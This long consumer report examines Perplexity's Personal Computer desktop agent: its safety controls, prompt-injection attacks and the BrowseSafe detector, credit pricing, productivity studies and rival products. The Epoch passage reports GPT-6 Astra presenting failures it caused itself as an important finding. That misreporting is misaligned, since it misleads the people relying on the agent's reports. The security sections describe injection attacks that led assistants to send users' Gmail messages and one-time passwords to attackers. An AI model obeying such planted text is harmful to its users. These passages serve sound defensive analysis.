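Perplexity says every session produces a full audit trail that the user can review, according to Gadget Hacks. But Adversa AI found that only Enterprise customers get structured audit logs, which they can feed into their security monitoring software. Pro and other individual subscribers get a basic activity history, with no alerts about unusual behaviour. This history may show that the agent sent an email, but perhaps not what it attached.

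Whether the user can reverse an action depends on the action:

| Action | Can the user reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Move or rename a file | Yes, with a record of its old name and location |
| Put a file in the Trash | Yes, until someone empties the Trash |
| Overwrite a file | Only with a backup or an earlier version |
| Change a meeting | Yes, but the guests may already have seen the change |
| Send an email | No, except within a few seconds in some email services |
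| Buy something | Only if the seller accepts a cancellation or return |
| Send private data to a stranger | No |

In the cloud, SPACE can save a session's memory and files as often as every minute and keep them for up to a week. Perplexity could probably use these copies to restore work inside the sandbox, but they wouldn't restore a file on the Mac or bring back an email.

The kill switch can't undo what the agent has already done. If the user presses it after the agent has sent 12 of 40 invitations, it stops only the remaining 28. It's also of little use when nobody is watching, such as when the café owner's price check runs at 2 a.m. Anyone who lets the agent edit important files should keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

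### The agent's own mistakes and deliberate attacks

The agent can fail by making a mistake, like choosing the wrong Maria, or because somebody deliberately tricks it. A low error rate is reassuring about mistakes but not about deliberate tricks.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000. Someone who gives it three tasks a day would see about one such mistake a year. But an attacker who finds a situation that causes the mistake can deliberately recreate it for thousands of users.

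The main attack of this sort is prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in a page, email or file for an instruction. It doesn't require breaking into any system. In a harmless example, a user asks for a summary of a pancake recipe, and the recipe's author has added a line asking any AI that reads the page to answer in rhyme. The agent treats that line as part of the user's request and writes a rhyming summary.

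This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the page together as text. Developers can label the two parts and train the model to follow only the user, but the model still has to tell them apart every time.

An attacker doesn't need access to the user's Mac. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who control a whole website and attackers who only post a comment or product description on a legitimate one.

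### Why three ordinary abilities are dangerous together

Prompt injection becomes much more serious when an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. A stranger's text can then instruct the agent to collect the private data and send it to the stranger.

A stranger can use an agent to steal data only if the agent reads text the user didn't write, has access to private data, and can send information out. An agent that can't send anything out could still delete files or give a misleading answer.

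Personal Computer often has all three. In the café owner's price check, the agent can access her spreadsheet and Gmail account, reads a wholesaler's website, and sends an email.

Blocking email wouldn't stop an agent from sending data to a stranger if it could still browse the web. A web address can contain text, and the site's owner can read that text when the agent opens the address.

### Comet's security record

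Personal Computer can operate the Comet browser, so weaknesses in Comet matter to Personal Computer's users. In April 2025, about three months before Comet's release, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for them. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes five demonstration attacks. In each, a user asked Comet's assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant copied the user's Gmail messages to a server the testers controlled. The text on the page posed as summarising instructions, a security check, a system message or a request from the user.

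One of the attacks worked only because the testers had made spelling mistakes. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the message as a fraud. It's hard to see how a developer could have predicted that, and a few successful tests don't prove that an agent is safe.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the company closed these gaps before launch. But those fixes didn't end the problem. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the browser company Brave hid instructions on a page, for example as white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary, Comet followed the hidden instructions and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that is logged in to both can carry information between them.

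Researchers reported more problems in 2026:

- **March:** Zenity Labs disclosed a weakness it called PleaseFix, which Intelligibberish's *Perplexity's Personal Computer Wants 24/7 Access to Your Files* (2026) counted as part of Perplexity's security record.
- **June:** The security firm LayerX disguised requests for private data as part of a game, a technique it called BioShocking. All six tools it tested leaked data, and most of their makers hadn't fixed the problem by the end of the month, as Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported. Comet was one of the browsers affected, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.
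- **September:** A technique called BragJack used malicious browser extensions to manipulate the agents in Comet, Chrome, Edge and other browsers, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*. It depends on a malicious extension in the user's browser, so removing unneeded extensions reduces the risk.

It's unclear how completely Perplexity has fixed the problems that came to light after the launch.

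A privacy class action reported on 30 November centres on the Comet browser's setting for access to browsing history (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). The plaintiffs allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even when the setting is off and the assistant hasn't been opened (Slashdot, 2026, *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse*). No court has yet decided whether that's true. If it is, the addresses alone could reveal, for example, which illnesses someone has been reading about.

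None of these reports describes an attack on Personal Computer, or a customer who lost files or money because of it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the product has been available on the cheaper plans only since May, and someone whose agent misfiles a document is unlikely to report it publicly.

### How BrowseSafe works

Perplexity's main published defence against prompt injection is BrowseSafe, which it developed with researchers at Purdue University. It checks text from outside before the agent acts on it, in several steps:

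1. Developers mark every tool that could return text from a stranger, such as one that opens web pages, emails, calendar events or uploaded files. A tool that only does calculations usually needs no mark.
2. When the agent uses a marked tool, BrowseSafe takes the original text and discards any AI-written summary of it, because an injection may already have influenced the summary.
3. A small AI model, the detector, looks for hidden instructions while the main model plans its next step, so the check causes little delay. It divides long texts into chunks, and one suspicious chunk is enough to block the whole text.
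4. A slower and more capable model can examine the borderline cases.
5. If BrowseSafe blocks a text, it replaces the tool's result in a way that lets the agent carry on with the task.

The rule about chunks makes it harder to hide an attack in a long page, but it can also increase false alarms. If the detector had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each chunk, independently of the others, it would block about 18% of harmless 20-chunk pages.

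Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on pages set aside from a collection of 14,719 artificial web pages, some with attacks and some without. Its F1 score was 90.4%, compared with 86.3% for the best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

Subtle attacks were harder to detect. Across all the models in the study, accuracy averaged 84.9% for attacks in explicit language but 74.6% for attacks worded like ordinary page text. The Decoder reported that attacks that used several languages reduced the detection rate to 76%.

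This first version also examined only text. Comet's assistant works from screenshots, so an instruction inside a picture could have reached it without BrowseSafe checking it. According to TechDefused, Perplexity called the detector "one layer in a broader defence approach" that also includes limited permissions and user confirmation.

### How far detectors can go

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, published in October 2026 by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers. They searched pages that a working browser agent had read over the previous year and found 58,036 that contained an attempt to redirect an agent. Prompt injection is therefore already common on real websites, though most attempts are weak. When the researchers tried a sample of the original attacks on seven agents, between 0.5% and 4% succeeded.

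The new detectors are much better than the first one. The text version scored 98.3% on the HTML of web pages and wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% and wrongly flagged 14.3%. A separate detector now covers screenshots. It scored 93.3% and wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless pages.

However, a model can recognise an attack and still follow it. The researchers showed each model the same page twice, once to check for an attack and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, it had correctly flagged the page in the separate check. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged the page and followed the instruction on 15.8% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The test was fairly strict, because even a partial move towards the instruction counted as following it, and the models were told not to pause for confirmation.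 Still, the results are a good reason to have a separate detector that can block a page, instead of trusting the agent to ignore attacks it recognises.

The most worrying results came from adaptive attacks. The researchers gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and let it revise the text after every failure. Its success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five agents.

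They then added the new text detector to one of the weaker agents, which used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite:

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Harmless tasks the agent completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked nearly 95% of the original attacks, so it's useful against text that an attacker posts once and leaves unchanged. It mostly delayed persistent attackers rather than stopping them. It also blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, so a research job that opened 50 of them would lose three or four.

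Perplexity's own researchers helped produce this unflattering result, which makes it more credible. It may overstate the danger to Personal Computer, because the test didn't require a person to approve sensitive actions, and the agent was weaker than the models Perplexity uses by default. A real attacker also can't watch a victim's agent fail, though they could buy a subscription and practise on their own account.

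Stronger models were especially hard to push into taking an action. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 7.9% of the time when the goal was to change something, such as a file or a message, and 40.6% of the time when the goal was only to alter the agent's answer. Approval suits the first kind of attack because there is a specific action to approve. It does not prevent misleading answers, such as a product comparison that an injected sentence has biased towards one seller.

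Users may not notice an attack even afterwards. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector, the agent also finished the user's task.

*Building Browser Agents* argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out, and that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. Trail of Bits recommends giving an agent only the access its job requires. For example, the café owner could use a separate Comet login for the wholesaler, connect only the folder with the price list, and read the summary on the mini so that the agent doesn't need Gmail.

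## What the subscriptions and credits buy

When Perplexity opened Personal Computer to Pro subscribers in May, it gave them access to the agent but no monthly credits to run it. Credits cost $1 per 100. The day after the release, Gülen (2026) noted in *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users* that each plan's credit allowance limited how much people could use the agent.

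Pro subscribers got a one-time bonus of 4,000 credits, worth $40. But they could spend credits on Computer from March, so some had probably used up the bonus before the new Mac app came out. *Why Your Perplexity Credits Vanish (and How to Make 10K Last)* (Zieminski, 2026) explains that a subscription mostly buys access to the agent, and its work is charged separately, though many people think the subscription covers both.

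### Prices and allowances

This table gives the plans as they stood in June 2026, with later changes in the last column.

| Plan | Monthly price | Annual price | Monthly credits | One-time credits | Changes by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | None | None | Some US accounts can try Computer on the web |
| Pro | $20 | $200 | None | 4,000 | Some included Computer use each week |
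| Max | $200 | $2,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 | Teammates, a new type of agent |
| Enterprise Pro | $40 per person | $400 per person | 500 | None listed | None found |
| Enterprise Max | $325 per person | $3,250 per person | 15,000 | None listed | None found |

The Enterprise prices may be out of date because they come from *Perplexity Computer Cost*, a guide written before Pro subscribers got access to Computer in mid-March. The guide lists only 10,000 credits a month for Enterprise Max and no access to Computer for Enterprise Pro.

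It's unclear when Enterprise Pro members began to receive their 500 credits. *How Credits Work for Enterprise organizations*, a Perplexity guide for employees by Morales, lists the allowance, but in June it still described credit access for Enterprise Pro as "coming soon". Morales's guide for administrators lists the 500 credits without that note. Some companies on this plan may therefore have had access to the Mac agent in May without any included credits.

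Perplexity began including some Computer use each week in paid Pro plans on 9 November, according to Zieminski's November review. This was the most important change for individuals, and it partly fixed the problem with the May release.

### What a task costs

Perplexity's help article on credits divides tasks into four sizes. The dollar amounts and task counts below follow from the credit ranges.

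| Task size | Credits | Cost | Tasks covered by Pro's one-time 4,000 credits | Tasks covered by Max's monthly 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 to 350 | $1.00 to $3.50 | 11 to 40 | 28 to 100 |
| Complex | 350 to 950 | $3.50 to $9.50 | 4 to 11 | 10 to 28 |
| Heavy | 875 to 2,275 | $8.75 to $22.75 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 11 |
| Mega | 2,400 to 9,800 | $24.00 to $98.00 | 0 or 1 | 1 to 4 |

A heavy task can cost more than a month's Pro subscription. Even on Max, someone who runs one every working day will run out of credits in the first or second week, or the third at best. An Enterprise Pro member's 500 credits won't cover even the cheapest heavy task.

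Elsewhere, the same help article lists light tasks at only 15 to 70 credits. The difference matters most for repeated jobs. If the café owner's nightly price check counts as a light task, 30 runs a month would cost $4.50 to $21 at the lower range and $30 to $105 at the higher one.

Zieminski's own records fit the lower range better. A simple task such as a quick lookup cost her about 31 credits, a research job with several sources cost 50 to 70, and a full automation cost more than 100. She warned that other people's costs may differ, and she recorded these figures by June, before Perplexity changed many of Computer's default models. The figures are still a good reason to try a job once and check the charge before scheduling it.

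How often a task runs can affect its monthly cost more than its size does. A simple task that uses 31 credits per run costs about $9 a month if it runs daily and about $223 if it runs hourly.

Tasks also use more credits in longer conversations, because the model processes the earlier messages again before each answer. An audit of how well a website would do in search results cost Zieminski about 40 credits in a new conversation but 200 to 320 at the fiftieth message of a long one, with no better result. Starting a new conversation for each unrelated task is probably the easiest way to save credits.

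Perplexity says the background summaries it introduced in November cut credits per turn in long conversations by 7%, according to Releasebot. That saving is small compared with the earlier price increase, which was at least fivefold.

### Choosing between Pro and Max

Max costs $180 a month more than Pro and includes $100 worth of credits. For someone who only wants credits, Pro is therefore cheaper at any level of use, as long as they can buy as many as they need:

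| Credits used in a month | Pro plus purchased credits | Max | Saving with Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $40 | $200 | $160 |
| 8,000 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| 10,000 | $120 | $200 | $80 |
| 15,000 | $170 | $250 | $80 |

The saving stops shrinking at 10,000 credits because beyond that point both subscribers pay the same price for each extra credit. These figures exclude the one-time bonuses and Pro's new weekly allowance, which makes Pro cheaper still. With annual billing, the saving at 10,000 credits or more falls to $50 a month.

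In the first month, a new Max subscriber who gets the whole bonus at once has 45,000 credits for $200. A new Pro subscriber has 4,000 for $20 and would have to buy the other 41,000, for a total of $430. Max is cheaper that month for anyone who uses more than 22,000 credits. For someone who uses all 45,000, Pro's $80 monthly saving would then take almost three months to make up the $230 difference. So Max can suit someone with one very large project, who could then move down to Pro.

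Most people won't use nearly that much. Zieminski estimates that a light user, with a few research jobs a week, needs 1,500 to 2,500 credits a month, which would cost $35 to $45 on Pro, including the subscription. She says a user with one daily automation and some research would be close to Max's limit or over it. But by her own figures, a 100-credit daily automation uses only 3,000 credits a month. It would have to use about 333 credits a day to exhaust the Max allowance by itself.

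Max may also suit very heavy users better, because Pro's spending limits may stop them from buying enough credits. Perplexity promised Max subscribers "higher spend limits" when it opened Computer to Pro subscribers in March.

Everyone else has to decide whether Max's other features are worth at least $80 a month. Perplexity lists earlier access to new products, quicker access to the latest models, priority support and the highest weekly limit on browser-agent requests in Comet. Since 5 November, Max has also included Teammates, agents that take on a continuing role such as monitoring bug reports. Sugue (2026) reported in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users* that this early version was only for individual Max subscribers on the web. Enterprise Max customers, who pay more, didn't get it by default.

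An Enterprise Pro member who buys another 14,500 credits has 15,000, the same as an Enterprise Max member, but pays $185 in total instead of $325. For companies too, the more expensive plan makes sense only for its other features.

### When credits run out

Perplexity says that tasks paused for lack of credits resume automatically once the user has more. No work is lost, but a report due in the morning may arrive late.

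Subscribers can avoid this with auto-refill, which buys more credits whenever the balance drops below 500. According to *Perplexity Computer Cost*, auto-refill is off by default and the standard cap on purchases is $200 a month. A Pro subscriber who turns it on and keeps that cap could pay $220 in a month, more than the price of Max. It's better to set a lower cap first.

Monthly credits expire at the end of each month. Annual Enterprise subscribers also receive their credits monthly, according to Morales, so they can't save them up for a busy season.

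Colleagues cannot share their monthly credits. A company with 20 people on Enterprise Pro receives 10,000 credits a month in total, but if only three of them use the agent, those three can spend only 1,500 and the other 8,500 expire. To give them more, the company has to buy credits for a shared pool. Members draw on the pool after they finish their own allowance, up to a limit that an administrator sets. Pool credits expire only after 12 months in which nobody in the organisation uses any.

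If a task needs more credits than an employee has, the account's balance can go negative. Perplexity never charges the employee for the shortfall, according to Morales, but it may invoice the company.

Enterprise customers can't get a refund for credits or exchange them for cash. Perplexity's help article is inconsistent about what happens to individual subscribers' purchased credits after they cancel, so it's safest to use the credits before canceling.

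The deadline for requesting a refund of the Max subscription itself depends on the country. Perplexity allows 14 days in the EU, the UK and Turkey, and seven in South Korea and Brazil. Elsewhere, including the US, where a year of Max costs $2,000, customers have 24 hours to ask for a refund on a monthly plan and 48 hours on an annual one.

### Complaints about unpredictable costs

Early users often didn't know what a job would cost. In March, a product manager complained in a HackerNoon guide that Perplexity had explained credits only in general terms and hadn't made clear what particular tasks would cost. Two of the writer's automations used far more credits than expected, and the writer had to buy extra. The guide also mentions a failed run that got stuck in a loop and used $200 of credits.

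Perplexity responded by adding Plan Previews and a live credit count in May. By June, its guides for companies referred to "task credit ranges". Users can also look up what a task cost after it finishes.

The published ranges are wide but useful for a rough budget. The most expensive mega task costs about four times as much as the cheapest, and a user has to guess the right category before the agent starts. A plan helps with that guess, but the user can't know from it in advance whether a website will fail to load and the agent will try several other ways to get the same information.

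In her November review, Zieminski gave Computer five out of ten for cost predictability, her lowest score. She wrote that previews and monthly caps had helped but that the cost of each task still varied a lot. She advised developers who need a fixed price per task to skip the product. Her opinion is fairly credible because she had used Computer almost every day for nine months and generally liked it.

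Perplexity also annoyed some customers by charging for a feature they already had. *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser* (Cubbins, 2026) reported in September that letting the AI control Comet now required Computer credits. Pro subscribers understandably objected, since their plan then included no monthly credits.

### Why Perplexity charges by use

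A flat monthly price works well for a chatbot because most people ask a limited number of questions, and light users help pay for heavy users. An agent upsets this balance because it can run for hours while its owner sleeps, and one person can start many tasks at once.

Companies that charge a flat price give their heaviest users a large discount. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that a $200 subscription to ChatGPT or Claude could provide computing worth thousands of dollars, according to *'The math doesn't work'* (Caswell, 2026).

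Perplexity is less able to offer such a discount because it buys most of its frontier models from other companies. Claude Fable 5 cost $20.30 per task on Perplexity's research benchmark, so the company could lose money on a $20 Pro subscription after a single task. Credits pass the cost on to the people who use the agent most.

Credits also pass the cost of failure on to the customer. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, the customer may pay for every repetition, though Perplexity is much better placed to prevent it. A fixed price per task would give Perplexity a stronger reason to stop wasteful runs early. But it would also have to charge more for easy jobs to cover the difficult ones, so careful users might subsidize careless ones.

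It's unclear how much Perplexity marks up its suppliers' prices when it charges credits. It has some reason to keep costs down, since customers shocked by their first bill may not come back. In August it reported that improvements to Search as Code had cut the cost of real tasks by 8%.

Hybrid compute also reduces the bill, because only the cloud steps use credits. Perplexity pays no supplier for the steps that run on the Mac, so it can leave them out of the bill without losing money. A job done entirely in local-first mode should use no credits, although it still requires a subscription. That could suit someone who sorts hundreds of documents every week, even if they aren't particularly concerned about privacy.

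### The effect on revenue

Perplexity's revenue rose quickly after it launched Computer. Asplund's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* cites an estimate by Sacra, a research firm for investors, that annualised revenue was $500 million in April 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Sacra also reported a 50% jump in March, the first full month after the launch.

Computer probably caused much of that jump. It was available only on Max at first, and a Pro subscriber who moves up to Max adds as much revenue as nine new Pro subscribers. Credit sales would have added to this.

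On 17 November, Srinivas said Perplexity's annualised revenue had just passed $1 billion, according to a one-line Chinese report from Eastmoney, *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026). That is above the company's year-end target of $656 million.

These figures don't show how much Personal Computer contributed. Perplexity hasn't published separate revenue for the Mac agent, and between April and November it also released new enterprise features, a version for Nvidia machines and many new models. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so a month of unusually high credit sales can inflate it.

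Perplexity pays part of every dollar that customers spend on credits to the companies whose models it uses, and it hasn't disclosed how much it keeps.

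## How well it works, and how it compares with other desktop agents

The value of the credits depends on how much usable work they buy. Perplexity has published two sets of impressive figures on this, but both concern Computer, the cloud agent, so they are weak evidence about work with files and apps on a Mac. Both also rely on estimates of how long people would have taken to do the same work.

### The March claim

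The first figures came out in March, around the time Perplexity announced Personal Computer. After testing Computer internally on more than 16,000 queries, the company estimated that in four weeks the agent had done 3.25 years of work and saved about $1.6 million in labour costs, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks*. Srinivas also presented the numbers as estimates in Inshorts' *Perplexity Computer did 3 years of work in 4 weeks*.

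Perplexity measured the work against "institutional benchmarks" used by organisations such as McKinsey, Harvard, MIT and Boston Consulting Group. PYMNTS doesn't give the minutes or the hourly rate behind the totals, but some division narrows them down. The answer depends on what Perplexity meant by a year:

| | A working year of 2,080 hours | A calendar year of 8,760 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | 6,760 hours | 28,470 hours |
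| Value of an hour | About $237 | About $56 |
| Work per query | About 25 minutes | About 107 minutes |

Counting in calendar years implies a more normal wage. But it also implies 28,470 hours of work, which is nearly 14 ordinary working years, and Perplexity would surely have advertised that bigger number. So the company probably meant working years, and valued the work closer to a consultant's fee than an employee's pay.

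PYMNTS doesn't mention any deduction for the time staff spent checking and correcting results, or for results they threw away. If staff spent ten minutes per query on checking and correcting, that work would take about 2,670 hours. If they also discarded one result in five, the saving would fall from 6,760 hours to about 2,740.

Some of the work may also have been worth less than it would have cost to pay people to do it. An employee who can use an agent for free might ask it for a market report that nobody would have paid a consultant to write. Perplexity also didn't necessarily save $1.6 million in cash, because it still had to pay its employees for the hours they saved.

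### The June study

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) made a much more careful estimate in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. Yang is at Harvard, and the other three authors work for Perplexity, as the marketing news site PPC Land pointed out.

The study compared 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person had sent almost the same opening request to both Computer and Perplexity's ordinary search product. The sessions came from 8,357 users between February and May. Matching the requests is a good design because people otherwise tend to give the agent harder jobs. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, and the search product for 33 seconds. The study estimated that a person would need 269 minutes to finish the task with search alone and 36 minutes with Computer.

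The 26 minutes was measured, with very long sessions capped at three hours. The other ten of the 36 minutes are an assumed allowance for writing the request and reviewing the result. The 269 minutes comes from assigning a human time to each action Computer performed. A terminal command counted as five minutes, a file edit as ten, and a new file as 15.

This method can make a clumsy agent look more useful. If Computer creates a spreadsheet, gets a formula wrong and edits the file five times before it works, the study would count that as 65 minutes of human work, even though a competent person might have written the formula correctly the first time. As a check, the study also used a language model to estimate the human time from the request alone, which gave 227 minutes. This estimate avoids counting Computer's mistakes, but it's still a model's guess.

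The allowance for review time also looks low. Users sent an average of 5.3 messages per Computer session, which leaves less than two minutes to write each message and check the answer.

Still, the time saving would disappear only if the assumed human times were about seven times too high, or if people needed about four hours of oversight per task instead of ten minutes. So Computer probably saves time on the kind of task in the sample, provided the result is good enough to use.

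The study provides less evidence on that last point. It measured quality by what users did next, such as asking again or reporting an error. Users showed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of Computer's responses, compared with 2.9% for the search product. But PPC Land noted that a user who accepts a polished report with a mistake in it counts as satisfied. A user who notices the mistake and fixes it without telling the agent may also count as satisfied.

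PPC Land also cites a November 2025 study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford that compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. The agents were much faster but did worse work, and automation slowed people down by 17.7% once checking time was included. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the exact figure is out of date, but someone still has to check their work.

The study's direct observations show that Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, and in 24% it paused to ask for approval, which is useful to know for anyone planning to leave the agent alone.

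### What reviewers found

Zieminski reviewed Computer on the night it launched, and by dawn had two small apps, four sets of research and an automation. Her November review scores it by type of work:

| Type of work | Score out of 10 | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turning research into a finished document | 9 | It works in parallel, cites sources and delivers real files |
| Building small apps and dashboards | 7 | First versions are fast, but repeated attempts to deploy them are expensive |
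| Automations and recurring work | 7 | They work, but someone has to check the runs |
| Overall | 7.5 | Worth it for research-heavy work that the user reviews before it goes out |

She gives her highest score to jobs like the competitor example, which need nothing from the Mac. According to her earlier records, the research for such a job costs less than a dollar in credits. The scores are one person's opinion, but they fit the June study, in which research and analysis was the most common use of Computer, at about a quarter of queries.

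There is less evidence about Personal Computer itself. AInauten's *I gave Perplexity's agentic AI 5 complex tasks to run* summarises a review by someone who tried five multi-step tasks on a Mac, was impressed and planned to do it again. AInauten added that one review is little evidence of how the agent handles long runs, logins and failures. Those are the hard parts of a job like the café owner's nightly price check.

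### Tests of similar agents

The independent test results below are for other agents and models, not Personal Computer, but they give some idea of what to expect. Several are for models that Perplexity has offered in Computer, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to automate its own work in October by giving six models 11 tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders used the same standards as for human employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

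Despite the 65% score, Hong and her colleagues wrote that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, which a reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed.

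The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

The November round tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models often settled for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is worrying in an orchestrator, which has to judge its sub-agents' work.

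The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead tests agents on 240 real, paid freelance projects in 23 fields. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but Fable 5.2's work still fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects.

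The closest test for on-screen work is OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in September, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If Personal Computer performed similarly, it would fail about a quarter of tasks that depend on clicking through apps, and would often be slower than a person doing them by hand.

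GDPx, a much harder test from SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). The best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out at the start of November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). Few people will ask a Mac agent to design a chip, so the low score is weak evidence of how well an agent can tidy folders or compare prices.

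### Why these scores don't transfer directly

The software around a model, often called a harness, can greatly change the model's score. The harness determines which tools the model has, what information carries over between steps and whether the model can try again.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, are an extreme example. Willison noted that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and 62.7% with the test's standard one. OpenAI's harness let the model keep its reasoning from one request to the next. Using it also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

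Using a team of agents can also improve results. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) tested one model in two ways on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The model scored 78.8 as a coordinated team and 69.5 with ReAct, a simpler method in which a single agent alternates between thinking and acting. This is encouraging for Perplexity, which also divides work among sub-agents, but the benefit depends on how well they are coordinated.

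Sometimes the harness makes little difference. *DuMateBench* (2026) ran the same tasks in several agent products. With GPT-5.5, Claude Code scored 0.783 and OpenClaw 0.780, and both took a little under five minutes per task. DuMate scored highest, with 0.855 using Claude Opus 4.8, but it took 17 minutes per task and used more than five times as many tokens as Claude Code. Since DuMate shares its name with the benchmark, its makers may have been involved in the test.

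Personal Computer might also have scored about 0.78, since GPT-5.5 was Computer's default orchestrator at the time of the May release. But Computer's sub-agents often run on other models, and a high score for GPT-6 Astra is little guide to how well a cheaper model will handle a task. Working on a Mac adds other problems, such as missing permissions, unlabelled buttons and expired logins.

A fair test would run Personal Computer and its rivals on the same Mac, with the same files and tasks, and record how many corrections each agent needed, how long it took, and how many credits it used. A buyer can run a small version of this test with three or four tasks from an ordinary week.

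### The main alternatives

Four other products compete for much the same work. The Claude and ChatGPT prices below are those of early 2026.

| Product | Where it runs | Models | How it reaches apps | Limits on what it does | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Computer | Perplexity's servers and the Mac, or the Mac alone | Several companies' cloud models, or a local model | Connectors, Comet and Mac apps | Connected folders, and approval of sensitive actions | $20 a month, plus credits beyond any included use |
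| OpenClaw | A computer or server the user controls | Any the user connects, including local ones | Files, commands, a browser and add-ons | Mostly up to the user's settings | Free, plus the cost of the models |
| Claude Cowork | The user's computer, with the model in the cloud | Anthropic's | Connectors, a browser and screen control | Folders the user chooses, and approval of deletions | Claude plans from $20 a month |
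| OpenAI's Codex | The user's computer, with the model in the cloud | OpenAI's | Commands, plugins and screen control | A sandbox, and approval to go outside it | ChatGPT Plus, $20 a month |
| Siri AI | Apple devices and Apple's servers | Apple's, which draw on Google's Gemini | Actions that developers build into their apps | Confirmation of some actions | No subscription |

**OpenClaw** is the desktop agent most similar in concept to Personal Computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it in January 2026 after Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, and gave it its current name a few days later. In February he joined OpenAI, with a plan for a foundation to look after the project.

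OpenClaw had security problems almost as soon as it became popular. Researchers found a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's OpenClaw if the user clicked a malicious link, and the project issued a fix. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public library, some of which stole passwords. Many users had also left their agents reachable from the open internet.

Perplexity avoids some of this by running the service itself and choosing the ready-made connectors, but prompt injection affects both products. In April, heise online captioned its picture of the Perplexity Computer logo "Usage requires courage" and compared Personal Computer's control of the Mac to OpenClaw's.

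**Claude Cowork** is probably the most direct rival for office work. Anthropic released it in January 2026 as a version of Claude Code for people who don't program. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer, whereas Personal Computer normally uses a sandbox on Perplexity's servers. Claude subscribers can try Cowork without buying credits, but a long job may reach their plan's usage limit.

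**Codex** began as a coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra has made it much more useful for other work. OpenAI says the model can handle computer tasks involving online forms, customer records and calendars. Jozefiak (2026), whose agent runs on Anthropic's models, described it as "a generation ahead at using my computer" in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*. His preference for Claude makes the praise more convincing, though he wrote this only about a week after first trying the model.

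Perplexity also offers GPT-6 Astra, so the two products can use the same model. When they do, the main differences are the tools, limits and cost. Zieminski writes that Computer can also exchange tasks with ChatGPT Dots, another OpenAI product.

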